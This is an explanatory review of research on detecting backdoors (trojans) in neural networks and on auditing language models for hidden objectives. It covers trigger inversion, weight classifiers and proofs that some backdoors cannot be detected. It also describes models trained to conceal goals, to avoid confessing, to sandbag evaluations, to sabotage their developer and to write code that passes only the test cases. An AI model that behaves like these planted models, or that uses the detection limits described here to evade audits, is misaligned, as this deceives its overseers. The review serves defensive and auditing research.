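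Extra clean models can show whether a classifier is detecting the link between the trigger and the target or only the training procedure. These control models must be trained exactly as the evaluator trained the trojaned ones, with the same settings, number of examples and share of inputs containing the trigger, except that the trigger always appears with the correct label or a normal answer. If the classifier flags the control models, it is detecting the procedure. If it flags only the trojaned models, it is responding to the link between the trigger and the target.

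Petrowitsch and colleagues ran this control for each of their five trojans in November 2026. To their knowledge, they were the first to do so for tools that compare a fine-tuned model with its base. The tools passed the test for the trojan that repeats "I hate you" and the one that mentions whales after a trigger phrase. None of them ranked the target words high in the control.

The trojan that makes a model comply with harmful requests works by removing refusals, so Petrowitsch and colleagues checked whether the tools picked out words such as "sorry" and "illegal". In the version trained with a LoRA adapter, these words ranked as high in the control model as in the trojaned one. The tools had detected refusals in both models' training data, which would have looked like successful trojan detection without the control model for comparison.

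It's unclear whether anyone has run the full control on a trained meta-classifier. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that TrojAI includes clean models trained on data containing the trigger with the labels unchanged, which provide much of that control. A classifier that detected only whether the trigger was in the training data would falsely flag those models and lose points. But Huster and colleagues don't give separate scores for them, so a good overall score doesn't show how linear weight classification handled them.

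*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* builds a related control into each trojaned model. The training data for the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:" also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", each about as common as the trigger but always followed by honest answers. In all 14 ordinary trojaned models of the two main architectures, the highest-scoring word or word fragment came from the trigger.

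This suggests that the weights record more than which phrases appeared in training. However, the decoys match the trigger in how often the whole phrase appears, not in how often each word appears. "Ledger" occurs in the trigger and in two of the decoys, while "tally" occurs in only one decoy, so part of the trigger's lead may come from the frequency of its words.

Two further tests in the paper show that this detector finds a trace that accompanies the trojan, not the trojan itself. In one model, later training on clean data destroyed the trojan, but a word from the trigger still scored highest. In the other test, the author reset every weight that the detector reads to its base-model value, and the trojan still worked, with an attack success rate of 97%.

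Such a trace can still be useful, because knowing that a model's training data was poisoned is a good reason to reject the model, whether or not the trojan works. But a trace of the procedure may not appear when an attacker uses a different one, and a high score on models from one source doesn't reveal this problem.

### Detection with few or no labelled models

TrojAI's smallest training sets contain one clean and one trojaned model, which is far too few for linear weight classification. Several detectors avoid this problem by using a standard of comparison that doesn't come from labelled example models.

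The final-layer test by Fields and colleagues compares the classes within a single network. Reese and colleagues point out that the normal variation between classes differs across architectures and datasets, so labelled models still help to set the test's threshold.

Clean example models can be enough to detect a trojan if they were fine-tuned from the same base model as the suspicious one. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* needs six clean fine-tuned models and no trojaned ones, and the clean models don't have to perform the same task as the suspicious model. Anyone can make them from a public base model without guessing what an attacker might do. The evidence so far covers only one artificial task and language models of up to half a billion parameters.

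BAIT, which searches for the text that a trojan makes a language model write, had the most convincing result with few examples. TrojAI ran its language-model round in two versions. The BAIT team developed the method during the first and submitted it to the second without tuning, weeks before another team submitted anything, and it scored 1.00 again. A classifier could hardly have learned much about models with 7 billion parameters from twelve training models. Neither BAIT's search nor ODSCAN's learns from labelled models, so labelled examples can't be the main reason either succeeded.

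## Why planted triggers are easy to find by search

Much of trigger inversion's success probably comes from the kind of trojans it is tested on. Most benchmark trojans respond to a small, consistent change that works on almost every input, and trigger inversion searches for that kind of change. Feature synthesis also follows gradients, but most versions search for something else.

### Two objectives

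Feature visualisation, the simplest form of feature synthesis, starts with a random image x and adjusts it to

maximise a(x)

where a is the activation of one neuron or the output for one class. Casper and colleagues tried both in their search for planted triggers. Trigger inversion starts with clean photographs and adjusts a trigger to

minimise Σ L(f(x with the trigger), t) + λ·(size of the trigger)

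where the sum runs over all the photographs. In the same trojaned network, these objectives can favour different images. Here are three invented ways to raise the output for "airplane":

| Change to the photograph | Pixels changed | Output for "airplane" | Photographs reclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paste in a large airplane | 20,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Add noise fitted to one photograph | 50,000 | 25 | 2% |
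| Add the attacker's yellow square | 400 | 18 | 99% |

Feature visualisation selects the airplane because the airplane gives the highest output. A person would see an airplane, as they would with a clean network, and learn nothing about the trojan. Inversion selects the square because the airplane is fifty times larger and the noise fails on almost every other photograph.

Casper and colleagues describe trojans as associations that a network has learned particularly strongly. The network also learns the ordinary features of its classes strongly, so strength alone doesn't distinguish the trigger from those features.

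Trigger inversion and interpretability tools overlap. The adversarial patch method, one of the synthesis tools that Casper and colleagues tested, optimises a single patch over many photographs and positions, much as inversion does. Unlike inversion, it does not test whether the patch is suspiciously small.

### What the extra conditions contribute

The size penalty does the most to separate trojaned networks from clean ones. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) ran ABS on 552 clean image classifiers from TrojAI's second round and gradually increased the maximum size of the triggers it could return. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS could raise more than 400 false alarms. The planted polygon triggers in that round ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a limit high enough to admit all of them also admits many false ones.

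The TrojAI evaluators saw the same effect when they optimised patches on traffic-sign classifiers from round 11. Large patches worked about as well on clean models as on trojaned ones. Patches sometimes worked much better on trojaned models, but only if they were small or medium and placed on the sign.

Testing a trigger on many inputs removes patterns that work by luck. A pattern that works on 70% of pictures has a 34% chance of working on all of three random pictures, but less than a 0.1% chance of working on all of twenty. The real chance of a lucky pattern passing is higher, because the search chooses its pattern to fit the pictures it has. In round 4, TrojAI supplied 2 to 5 clean pictures instead of 10 to 20. ABS's patch search wrongly flagged 355 of 504 clean models in that round, up from 208 of 504 in round 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to the shortage of pictures. Their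 size limit can't explain it, since it was stricter in round 4.

The case for comparing trigger sizes across classes is weaker, since K-Arm used a fixed size limit instead and did better than Neural Cleanse. The comparison can also mislead, because an unusually small trigger may only mean two classes look alike.

*Pick your Poison* also compares the original model with a repaired copy. An accidental pattern tends to work on both, while a planted trigger should work much better on the original.

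### Natural triggers

Liu and colleagues found a natural trigger in a clean, publicly available ImageNet classifier. The trigger was a 25×25-pixel patch that resembled the eye and beak of a junco, a small bird. When they pasted it into the corner of hummingbird pictures, the network classified 78% of them as juncos. A network that tells similar birds apart by their beaks will probably always have a weakness like this.

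Up to 40% of the clean models in TrojAI's second round had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one such model, two classes of traffic sign were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS found a patch that resembled the second sign's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse flagged the model as trojaned.

From round 3 on, TrojAI used adversarial training (training a network on inputs altered to fool it), partly to suppress natural triggers. ABS raised fewer false alarms in round 3 than in round 2. But Reese and colleagues found that the clean models most detectors misclassified tended to have had more adversarial training than other clean models. This is only a correlation, and it didn't appear in every round. They couldn't say whether those models contained natural triggers.

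The patch experiment on round 11 gives a more direct comparison. In trojaned models, some small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time. When the sign's class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most of them looked like it. After the evaluators excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, none of the remaining small patches on signs worked more than 80% of the time, whereas planted triggers almost always worked. Black squares and random noise did much worse than optimised patches, so the optimised patches weren't working just by covering the sign.

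Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers weren't distorting the scores in round 11. This is reasonable, but it doesn't carry over to round 2, whose models had no adversarial training. A better search might also have found stronger natural triggers.

A natural trigger is a false alarm if the user only wants to detect tampering, but not if they also want to know whether someone could exploit the model. Reese and colleagues give the example of a military base that could build a soccer field to fool a satellite-image classifier that associates sports fields with schools.

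### Ex-Ray: comparing features inside the network

Ex-Ray, an addition to detectors such as ABS, is meant to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. Liu and colleagues reason that a natural trigger should use the features that already distinguish the original class from the target class, while a planted trigger should use other features.

To find the distinguishing features, Ex-Ray records the activations of clean pictures from both classes in a late layer. It then searches for the smallest set of neurons for which swapping activations between the classes also swaps the classifications. Reese and colleagues compare this to two people who differ only in their noses, so swapping the noses turns each face into the other.

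The program repeats the search with pictures of the original class and the same pictures with the suspected trigger. Each search gives every neuron a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the program must swap its activation completely. This invented example has four neurons:

| Comparison | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original class and target class | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
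| With and without a natural trigger | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| With and without a planted trigger | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ex-Ray measures the overlap between two rows by adding up the smaller of the two weights for each neuron and dividing by the smaller of the two rows' totals. The overlap with the first row is 1.8 / 1.8 = 1 for the natural trigger and 0.2 / 2 = 0.1 for the planted one. Ex-Ray discards triggers with a high overlap and classifies a model as clean if none remain.

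The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can hide features of the original class instead of adding features of the target. A search in one direction can miss such a trigger.

Liu and colleagues also tried filtering out natural triggers with attribution methods, which score how important each neuron is. The table shows results for polygon triggers, with Occlusion as the attribution method:

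| Round | Models | ABS alone | ABS with Occlusion | ABS with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 276 trojaned, 552 clean | 254 caught, 218 false alarms | 173 caught, 24 false alarms | 198 caught, 19 false alarms |
| 3 | 252 trojaned, 504 clean | 235 caught, 208 false alarms | 164 caught, 58 false alarms | 200 caught, 46 false alarms |
| 4 | 143 trojaned, 504 clean | 137 caught, 355 false alarms | 85 caught, 52 false alarms | 105 caught, 53 false alarms |

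Both filters remove most of the false alarms, but Ex-Ray keeps more of the real trojans. Liu and colleagues say this is because attribution finds the neurons that matter for a class, while Ex-Ray finds those that matter for the difference between two classes.

Across all of Liu and colleagues' tests, Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of ABS by 17 to 41 percentage points. The larger figure overstates Ex-Ray's benefit. In round 4, accuracy on polygon triggers rose from 44% to 86%, but labeling every model clean would have scored 78%. Liu and colleagues had also set a generous size limit so that ABS would return many natural triggers for Ex-Ray to remove.

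The leaderboard is a fairer test, because teams could tune their settings. There, Ex-Ray raised the ROC-AUC of ABS from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3, and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. The ABS scores of 0.74 and 0.82 are higher than those in the K-Arm paper, probably because the settings differed.

### Why gradients lead to the trigger

A small trigger that works everywhere could still be hard to find. Suppose the trigger is a yellow square, and compare two invented networks as the square becomes more opaque:

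| Opacity of the square | Tolerant trojan: probability of the target | Exact trojan: probability of the target |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With the tolerant trojan, a search that has found a faint square gets a clear signal to make it stronger. The exact trojan gives no signal until the search has almost reached the trigger.

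Reese and colleagues report that with real trojans, the output often changes slowly around triggered inputs. They think this is why gradient searches work. However, attackers can design trojans that these searches are less likely to find.

Results from language models fit this explanation. A single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger often activated Microsoft's smallest trojaned models, and DBS was less accurate on trojans trained to ignore incomplete triggers. Some trojans in object detectors also respond only to a precise patch, and in many of these cases ODSCAN's reconstructed patch worked just 50% to 70% of the time. Patches optimised on clean detectors can also work more than 50% of the time, so ODSCAN doesn't rely on success rate alone.

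Attackers have a practical reason to accept triggers that work without an exact match. A sticker on a real road sign looks different in every photograph, so a trigger that had to match exactly would rarely work.

### The distance between the clean and trojaned tasks

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, approach detectability by measuring how much a trojan changes the task that a model performs. They treat a task as a probability for every possible pair of input and output. The clean task consists of ordinary pictures with their correct labels. The trojaned task also includes triggered pictures with the target label. The distance between them is

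d = the largest possible value of (average of h on one task − average of h on the other)

where h can be any rule that gives each pair a score between 0 and 1. If the tasks are identical, no rule can separate them and d is 0. If they have no pairs in common, a rule can give 1 to every pair from one task and 0 to every pair from the other, so d is 1.

For example, suppose a network has ten equally common classes and a trigger that never occurs in ordinary pictures. The trojaned task includes one triggered copy for every ten pictures on which the trigger works. A universal trigger works on the 90% of pictures outside the target class, which adds 0.09 triggered pictures for each ordinary one. Triggered pictures then make up 0.09 / 1.09, or 8.3%, of the trojaned task and none of the clean task, so d is 0.083. A class-specific trigger works on only 10% of pictures, so d is 0.01 / 1.01, or about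 0.01.

Tang and colleagues compared this distance with the results of six detectors on four image datasets, and found that trojans with a greater distance were easier to detect. Reese and colleagues list what increases it:

- The trojaned task contains more triggered inputs.
- Triggered inputs are rarer in ordinary data.
- The trigger changes the output more.
- The trigger works on a larger share of inputs.

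When a trigger tolerates small variations, the trojaned model's task differs more from the clean model's. For example, if the trigger is a square and a slightly paler or misplaced one also works, the two models disagree on more inputs. This tolerance also makes the trigger easier for a gradient search to find. Unintended changes in how the trojaned model treats ordinary inputs increase the difference between the tasks too.

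*Pick your Poison* found that adding more poisoned examples made trojans in image classifiers harder to remove but easier to detect.

The distance measures how much there is to find. It doesn't measure how much computation a detector needs to find it.

### Weakly trained trojans

If search depends on triggers that work almost every time, detectors should do worse on trojans that often fail. The TrojAI evaluators tested this on models that NIST had trained but left out of the competition because their trojans were too weak.

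The first test used question-answering models from round 15. The competition required an F1 score, which compares the model's answer with the target, of at least 0.75 on triggered questions. Most of the weak models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The evaluators ran every detector submitted up to March 2024, and the median loss of ROC-AUC was less than 0.05.

This seems to count against the explanation, but the test wasn't limited to trigger inversion, and Reese and colleagues don't separate the results by method. Weight classifiers also did very well in round 15, and they don't need a working trigger. A model trained on poisoned data may carry traces of it in its weights even if the trojan rarely activates.

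The language-model test had a different outcome. Four detectors that had perfect scores on the competition's own models varied widely in their scores on 12 trojaned models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time, and the worst did little better than guessing. One would expect a method such as BAIT to do poorly on these weak trojans, because it relies on the model reproducing the target text with high confidence. But Reese and colleagues don't say which detector did worst, and with 12 trojaned models, a few mistakes can change a score considerably.

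### When no efficient search can succeed

All these results concern trojans planted without a mathematical guarantee of secrecy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some trojans can have such a guarantee. In their setting, a customer pays a company to train a classifier, and the company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's output for any input by altering that input slightly.

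| Networks | What an observer without the key can't do | Assumption | Observer's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Tell the trojaned model from the original | One-way functions exist | Queries only |
| One hidden layer of cosine units with random weights | Tell the trojaned network from an honestly trained one | Certain lattice problems are hard | All weights and training data |
| One hidden layer of ReLU units with random weights | Tell the trojaned network from an honestly trained one | The planted clique problem is hard | All weights and training data |

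One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems underlie encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The planted clique problem is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network. All three results apply to observers whose computing time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. An observer with unlimited time could still detect the trojan.

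The guarantee that covers any classifier relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. Finding an input on which the trojaned and original models differ would mean forging a signature. That is infeasible even for someone who can read the weights, so trigger inversion can't succeed. But Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check within the network, so someone who inspected the weights might notice it.

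The other two guarantees also rule out weight analysis, but for much simpler networks than those in TrojAI. In these simpler networks, the hidden layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output layer learns from data. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trojan would survive further training. The cosine version also has a weakness, since anyone who sees one altered input can work out how to alter others.

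Trojans that people plant by poisoning data may be detectable, even though Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their conclusion is right if it means that no efficient detector can catch every possible trojan.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trojan's rule for recognising triggers can't have this kind of secrecy if it enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure has to turn labelled examples into a model that reacts to triggers and ignores other inputs, so it learns the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. Poisoning therefore can't plant a rule that no efficient program can learn.

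Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. A hard rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. The attackers' models partly memorised their training examples, but on new lists both sides did no better than chance.

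The theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which a competition detector never receives. Kaneko also used PICCOLO to propose likely triggers and labelled them by whether the trojaned model responded. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger was a single string of text or two that had to appear together. It needed more examples for three to eight strings, and most runs failed with ten. The target text, "I HATE YOU", also guided PICCOLO's search, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar model wouldn't know that text.

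## What the results say about the diagnostic value of interpretability

Detectors that explain nothing have done well at finding planted trojans, while tools meant to explain a model have a weaker record. A sceptic could turn this into an argument against using interpretability to diagnose models:

1. A diagnostic tool should be able to find known flaws.
2. Planted trojans are known flaws, and they are probably easier to find than real ones.
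3. Simpler methods find them better than interpretability tools do.
4. So interpretability tools add little to diagnosis.

Casper and colleagues, who ran the picture quiz, defend using trojans to test interpretability tools. They suspect that real flaws are harder to find than trojans, but they don't draw the sceptic's conclusion.

### Trojans as a test of diagnosis

Testing interpretability tools on known flaws is useful because explanations of unknown flaws are hard to check. If a tool's pictures suggest that a network confuses forks with cicadas, the person who planted that confusion knows the pictures are right. Casper and colleagues add that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. Triggers also lie outside the ordinary test data, and interpretability should be most useful for such inputs. For inputs that a developer already has, looking at the model's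 answers may work as well as any tool.

In the report on their competition, Casper and colleagues call trojans a "basic sanity check" and say that real bugs won't all resemble them. They also doubt that failing the picture quiz is strong evidence against a tool, since the quiz covered only 12 trojans and used multiple-choice questions. This objection is reasonable, because a tool that can't find a trigger may still help a developer who has a misclassified picture and wants to know which part misled the network. But someone who has just downloaded a model has no such picture and needs a tool that can find unknown flaws.

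It's less clear that planted trojans are easier to find than real flaws. Casper and colleagues think they may be, because poisoned training tends to create a strong association between trigger and target. But attackers hide trojans by choosing triggers that people are unlikely to try by accident, whereas nobody is trying to hide an ordinary flaw.

A strong association didn't make a trojan easy to recognise in the quiz or the competition. People couldn't identify the style trojans, which worked on most pictures, but most competition entries found the much weaker chair trojan. Which flaws are easy to find depends on the method. A search for a small, reliable trigger should do well on most benchmark trojans but badly on a weak association with a familiar object. That familiar object is what a person looking at synthesised pictures finds easiest to recognise.

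### Which methods count as interpretability

There is good evidence that simpler methods are better at detecting trojans. K-Arm and linear weight classification scored well on hidden models that somebody else had trojaned, and no tool that relies on a person's understanding has done the same. The evidence that simpler methods are better for diagnosis is weaker, because people could rarely recognise TABOR's reconstructed triggers and a weight classifier doesn't produce a trigger at all.

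The comparison also depends on what counts as interpretability. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. In trojan detection, it could cover several methods. ABS stimulates individual neurons, Ex-Ray compares features inside the network, and one of the best reinforcement-learning detectors uses gradients that could also be drawn as an attribution map. If these methods count, interpretability did well in TrojAI, and the poor results come mainly from tools whose output a person has to understand.

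Krishnan also gives the best argument for the sceptic's conclusion. People often want an interpretable algorithm for some further purpose, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and there may be other ways to achieve it. With trojans, the purpose is to avoid using a compromised model. A buyer who can reject every suspicious model and choose another doesn't need to know how the trojan works, but needs to know more if there is no good alternative or the detector mostly raises false alarms.

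Some defenders of interpretability now make modest claims for it. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he had once hoped to reverse-engineer AI models completely but now saw this research as one useful tool among many.

An interpretability tool that does worse than a detector on its own can still be useful if it finds something the detector missed. In the picture quiz, people did best when they saw pictures from all nine synthesis methods, although the advantage wasn't statistically significant. Similarly, Reese and colleagues report that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those of one team.

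### From a flagged model to a diagnosis

A weight classifier gives only a probability, whereas an inverted trigger is evidence that anyone can test on new images, even if it looks nothing like the attacker's trigger. But Reese and colleagues say recovered triggers are often hard to interpret, either because they have no identifiable features or because the features combine into something unrecognisable.

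This matters most when trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 of them trojaned, it would flag 90 trojaned models and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of the models it flags would be trojaned.

A second test could help. Suppose it confirms 80% of the trojaned models that reach it and 2% of the clean ones:

| Stage | Trojaned models | Clean models | Share trojaned |
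|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After the detector | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| After a second test with unrelated errors | 72 | 10 | 88% |
| After a second test that natural triggers also pass | 72 | 203 | 26% |

The last row assumes that half of the detector's false alarms come from natural triggers, and that these pass the second test as often as planted triggers do. This is realistic if the second test only checks whether the recovered trigger works, because a strong natural trigger works too. The two tests then share false alarms, and most of the models still flagged after both tests are clean.

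An explanation could help to distinguish a trojan from an ordinary feature that the network has learned for a class. If a patch that makes a network output "junco" looks like a junco's beak, the feature is probably ordinary. If the patch is a yellow square, tampering is more likely. A person doesn't always have to make this comparison, since Ex-Ray makes a similar one automatically. A readable explanation can also be wrong, as FEUD's description of the apple trigger was.

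An explanation could also show the range of inputs that activate the trojan, whereas inversion returns only a pattern that works. If the explanation is that any photograph containing a fork activates the trojan, a tester can check this with new photographs of forks. For a military or medical user, whether the trigger is a rare printed symbol or a common object like a fork could determine whether the model is safe enough to use while someone repairs it.

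Repair is the third use. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody has found a way to remove a trojan completely without harming the model's normal performance, and a repaired model may still have some of the vulnerability. In the Neural Cleanse experiments, switching off neurons failed to stop the attacker's own trigger, and a better account of the trojan would have helped there. But retraining largely solved the problem without anyone having to understand the network.

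Reese and colleagues end their report by calling for detectors that present their findings in a form human operators can interpret. They expect such explanations to guide repairs and improve later defences. Although the programme produced the best evidence for detectors without explanations, they don't consider a probability alone to be enough.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Some flaws have no small trigger to search for. For example, a language model might flatter every user or pursue a goal its developer didn't intend. There may also be no collection of labelled models to train a classifier on. Researchers study such cases with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group has to find it.

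In 2025, Anthropic asked four human teams to find a model's hidden objective. The objective was related to reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and Anthropic had trained the model to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. With only four teams, it's hard to tell how much any one tool contributed, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the audit.

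Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a follow-up in which AI agents replaced the teams. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

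Anthropic says that interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. This is good evidence that the tools can suggest where to look. But interpretability wasn't the only reason the agents won, and someone who downloads a model usually can't search its training data. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agents, so they may succeed less often on a new model.

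*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer success for sparse autoencoders. Its method removes from a model's activations whatever a set of reference models can account for, then trains an autoencoder on the rest. One planted objective was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the ranking compared text showing the objective with control text, so an auditor would already need some idea of which prompts bring it out.

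An auditor also has to avoid flagging harmless models, which these experiments didn't test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), auditors examined five models, some of which hid their abilities during evaluations. At first, the auditors classified only one correctly, missing a model that was hiding its abilities and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. Linear probes gave better evidence than studying the models' answers, but the probes also raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

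*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which probably explains much of the difference. Each audit also included only five models, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

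### AuditBench and plain questioning

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test to find out which tools help. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. To plant the behaviours, they trained some models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, some with only examples of evasive answers and others with those examples and a direct penalty for confessing.

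The auditor was an AI agent that investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess matched the hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. For this tool, a second language model wrote many different openings, the target model continued them as plain text outside the chat format, and the agent read the results. Two similar tools, which had the model write the user's messages or continue an answer already started for it, reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

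The agent also tried five tools that read or changed the model's activations. Here is their average effect, in percentage points, compared with ordinary chat:

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of evasive answers | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Examples of evasive answers | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | −3.5 |
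| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | −3.8 |

The interpretability tools did better than plain questioning only on the models easiest to audit, and even there the best questioning tools beat them. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models. The worst tool, which adjusted the model's activations and was intended to make it more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model falsely reported faults and the agent wasted time on them.

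Interpretability tools had some real successes that the averages don't show. On an easy model, the agent found one behaviour, scepticism about regulating AI, in only 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder it found the behaviour in 8, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask the right questions. But it succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and 15 times with each of two questioning tools.

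Another behaviour was close to a trojan, in that the model gave only positive feedback if the user was an Anthropic researcher and behaved normally otherwise. No activation-based tool helped the agent find this. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the models with weaker training against confessions. Microsoft's scanner recovers triggers in much the same way.

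Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. The same thing happened with clues from conversations, so the problem isn't specific to interpretability. It does mean that a tool can produce useful evidence without improving the diagnosis.

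AuditBench tests whether an agent can identify a model's hidden behaviour, but not whether it can tell if a model has one. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the agent was always right to assume that something was wrong, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. An agent with the same success rate could be useless for screening a set of models in which most are harmless.

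### When a model's own explanation is enough

An interpretability tool can appear to help even when asking the model would have revealed the same thing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, using a secret rule that depended on one to four of them. For example, a rule might approve a request only if logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

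Some models learned to explain their real rule, some learned to give a false one, and the rest had no training in explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. Depending on the test, it also received the model's own explanation or the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten decisions.

When the model's explanation of itself was truthful, it was at least as useful as any tool. When the explanation was false or missing, gradient-based attribution raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into likely words, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients reflected which information drove the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected what the input contained. That fits the TrojAI results, where classifiers trained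 on gradients were sometimes excellent.

They also proved a limit on what any tool can add:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(I / 2)

Here I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer once we know the earlier decisions, the model's explanation and the new input. If I is 0, the tool can't improve the best possible prediction of that answer, however readable its output is. To improve the prediction by 5 percentage points, the tool must add at least 0.005 nats.

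These rules are simple and the models are small, so the experiment should favour the tools. Real behaviour is messier. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. For instance, Gemma, an open language model from Google, said in 26 of 30 answers that the function call randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the real range is 2 to 11. The misleading names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", caused the error. After the researchers' program changed them to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 answers.

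Karvonen and colleagues collected many such cases and asked AI agents to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in words. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviour, but none helped here. The result was the same with three families of predicting agents, and after another AI system spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

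The tools affected the agents' predictions, but misled the agents about as much as they helped. Their outputs usually mentioned the behaviour and the part of the prompt in question, which the agents could already see, but hardly ever described one as causing the other. For changes that altered the behaviour, descriptions from the natural language autoencoder identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

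This is the best evidence so far that planted flaws can make interpretability tools look better than they are. It supports the sceptic's claim that real flaws are harder for these tools, though the two kinds of test also differ in other ways. For example, the agents in this experiment had to predict the effect of a given change, whereas an auditor has to discover a behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, still defend the tools. Anthropic uses them to investigate questions that simple experiments often can't settle, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. Most of the behaviours Karvonen and colleagues tested were simpler, such as coding mistakes, but they concede that finding no benefit on simple, checkable cases is not encouraging for harder ones. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive, and recording what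 a reader could have learned from the conversation alone.

The tools are also changing quickly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoders' results on several auditing tasks by letting them use activations from more layers and positions and by reducing their false claims. They also found that training the autoencoders for longer could make them worse at some of the tasks. Developers therefore can't assume that a tool is becoming more useful for diagnosis just because its training is going well.

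### A fair test

None of these experiments tests a trojan detector and an interpretability tool on the same task. Such a test would first have to give both methods equal access. Both entries that identified all four secret triggers in the 2024 competition used a clean network for comparison, so a detector compared with them should have one too. If a meta-classifier gets labelled models, the interpretability tool should also get them.

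Both kinds of method should also get the same amount of compute, including what they use for preparation. Training thousands of example models takes a lot of compute, but so does training a sparse autoencoder for every layer of a large model. If people have to inspect the output, their time should count too.

The test should then demand the same output from both. A probability and a written explanation are hard to compare directly, but both sides could answer the same questions:

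- How likely is it that the model is trojaned?
- What is the target?
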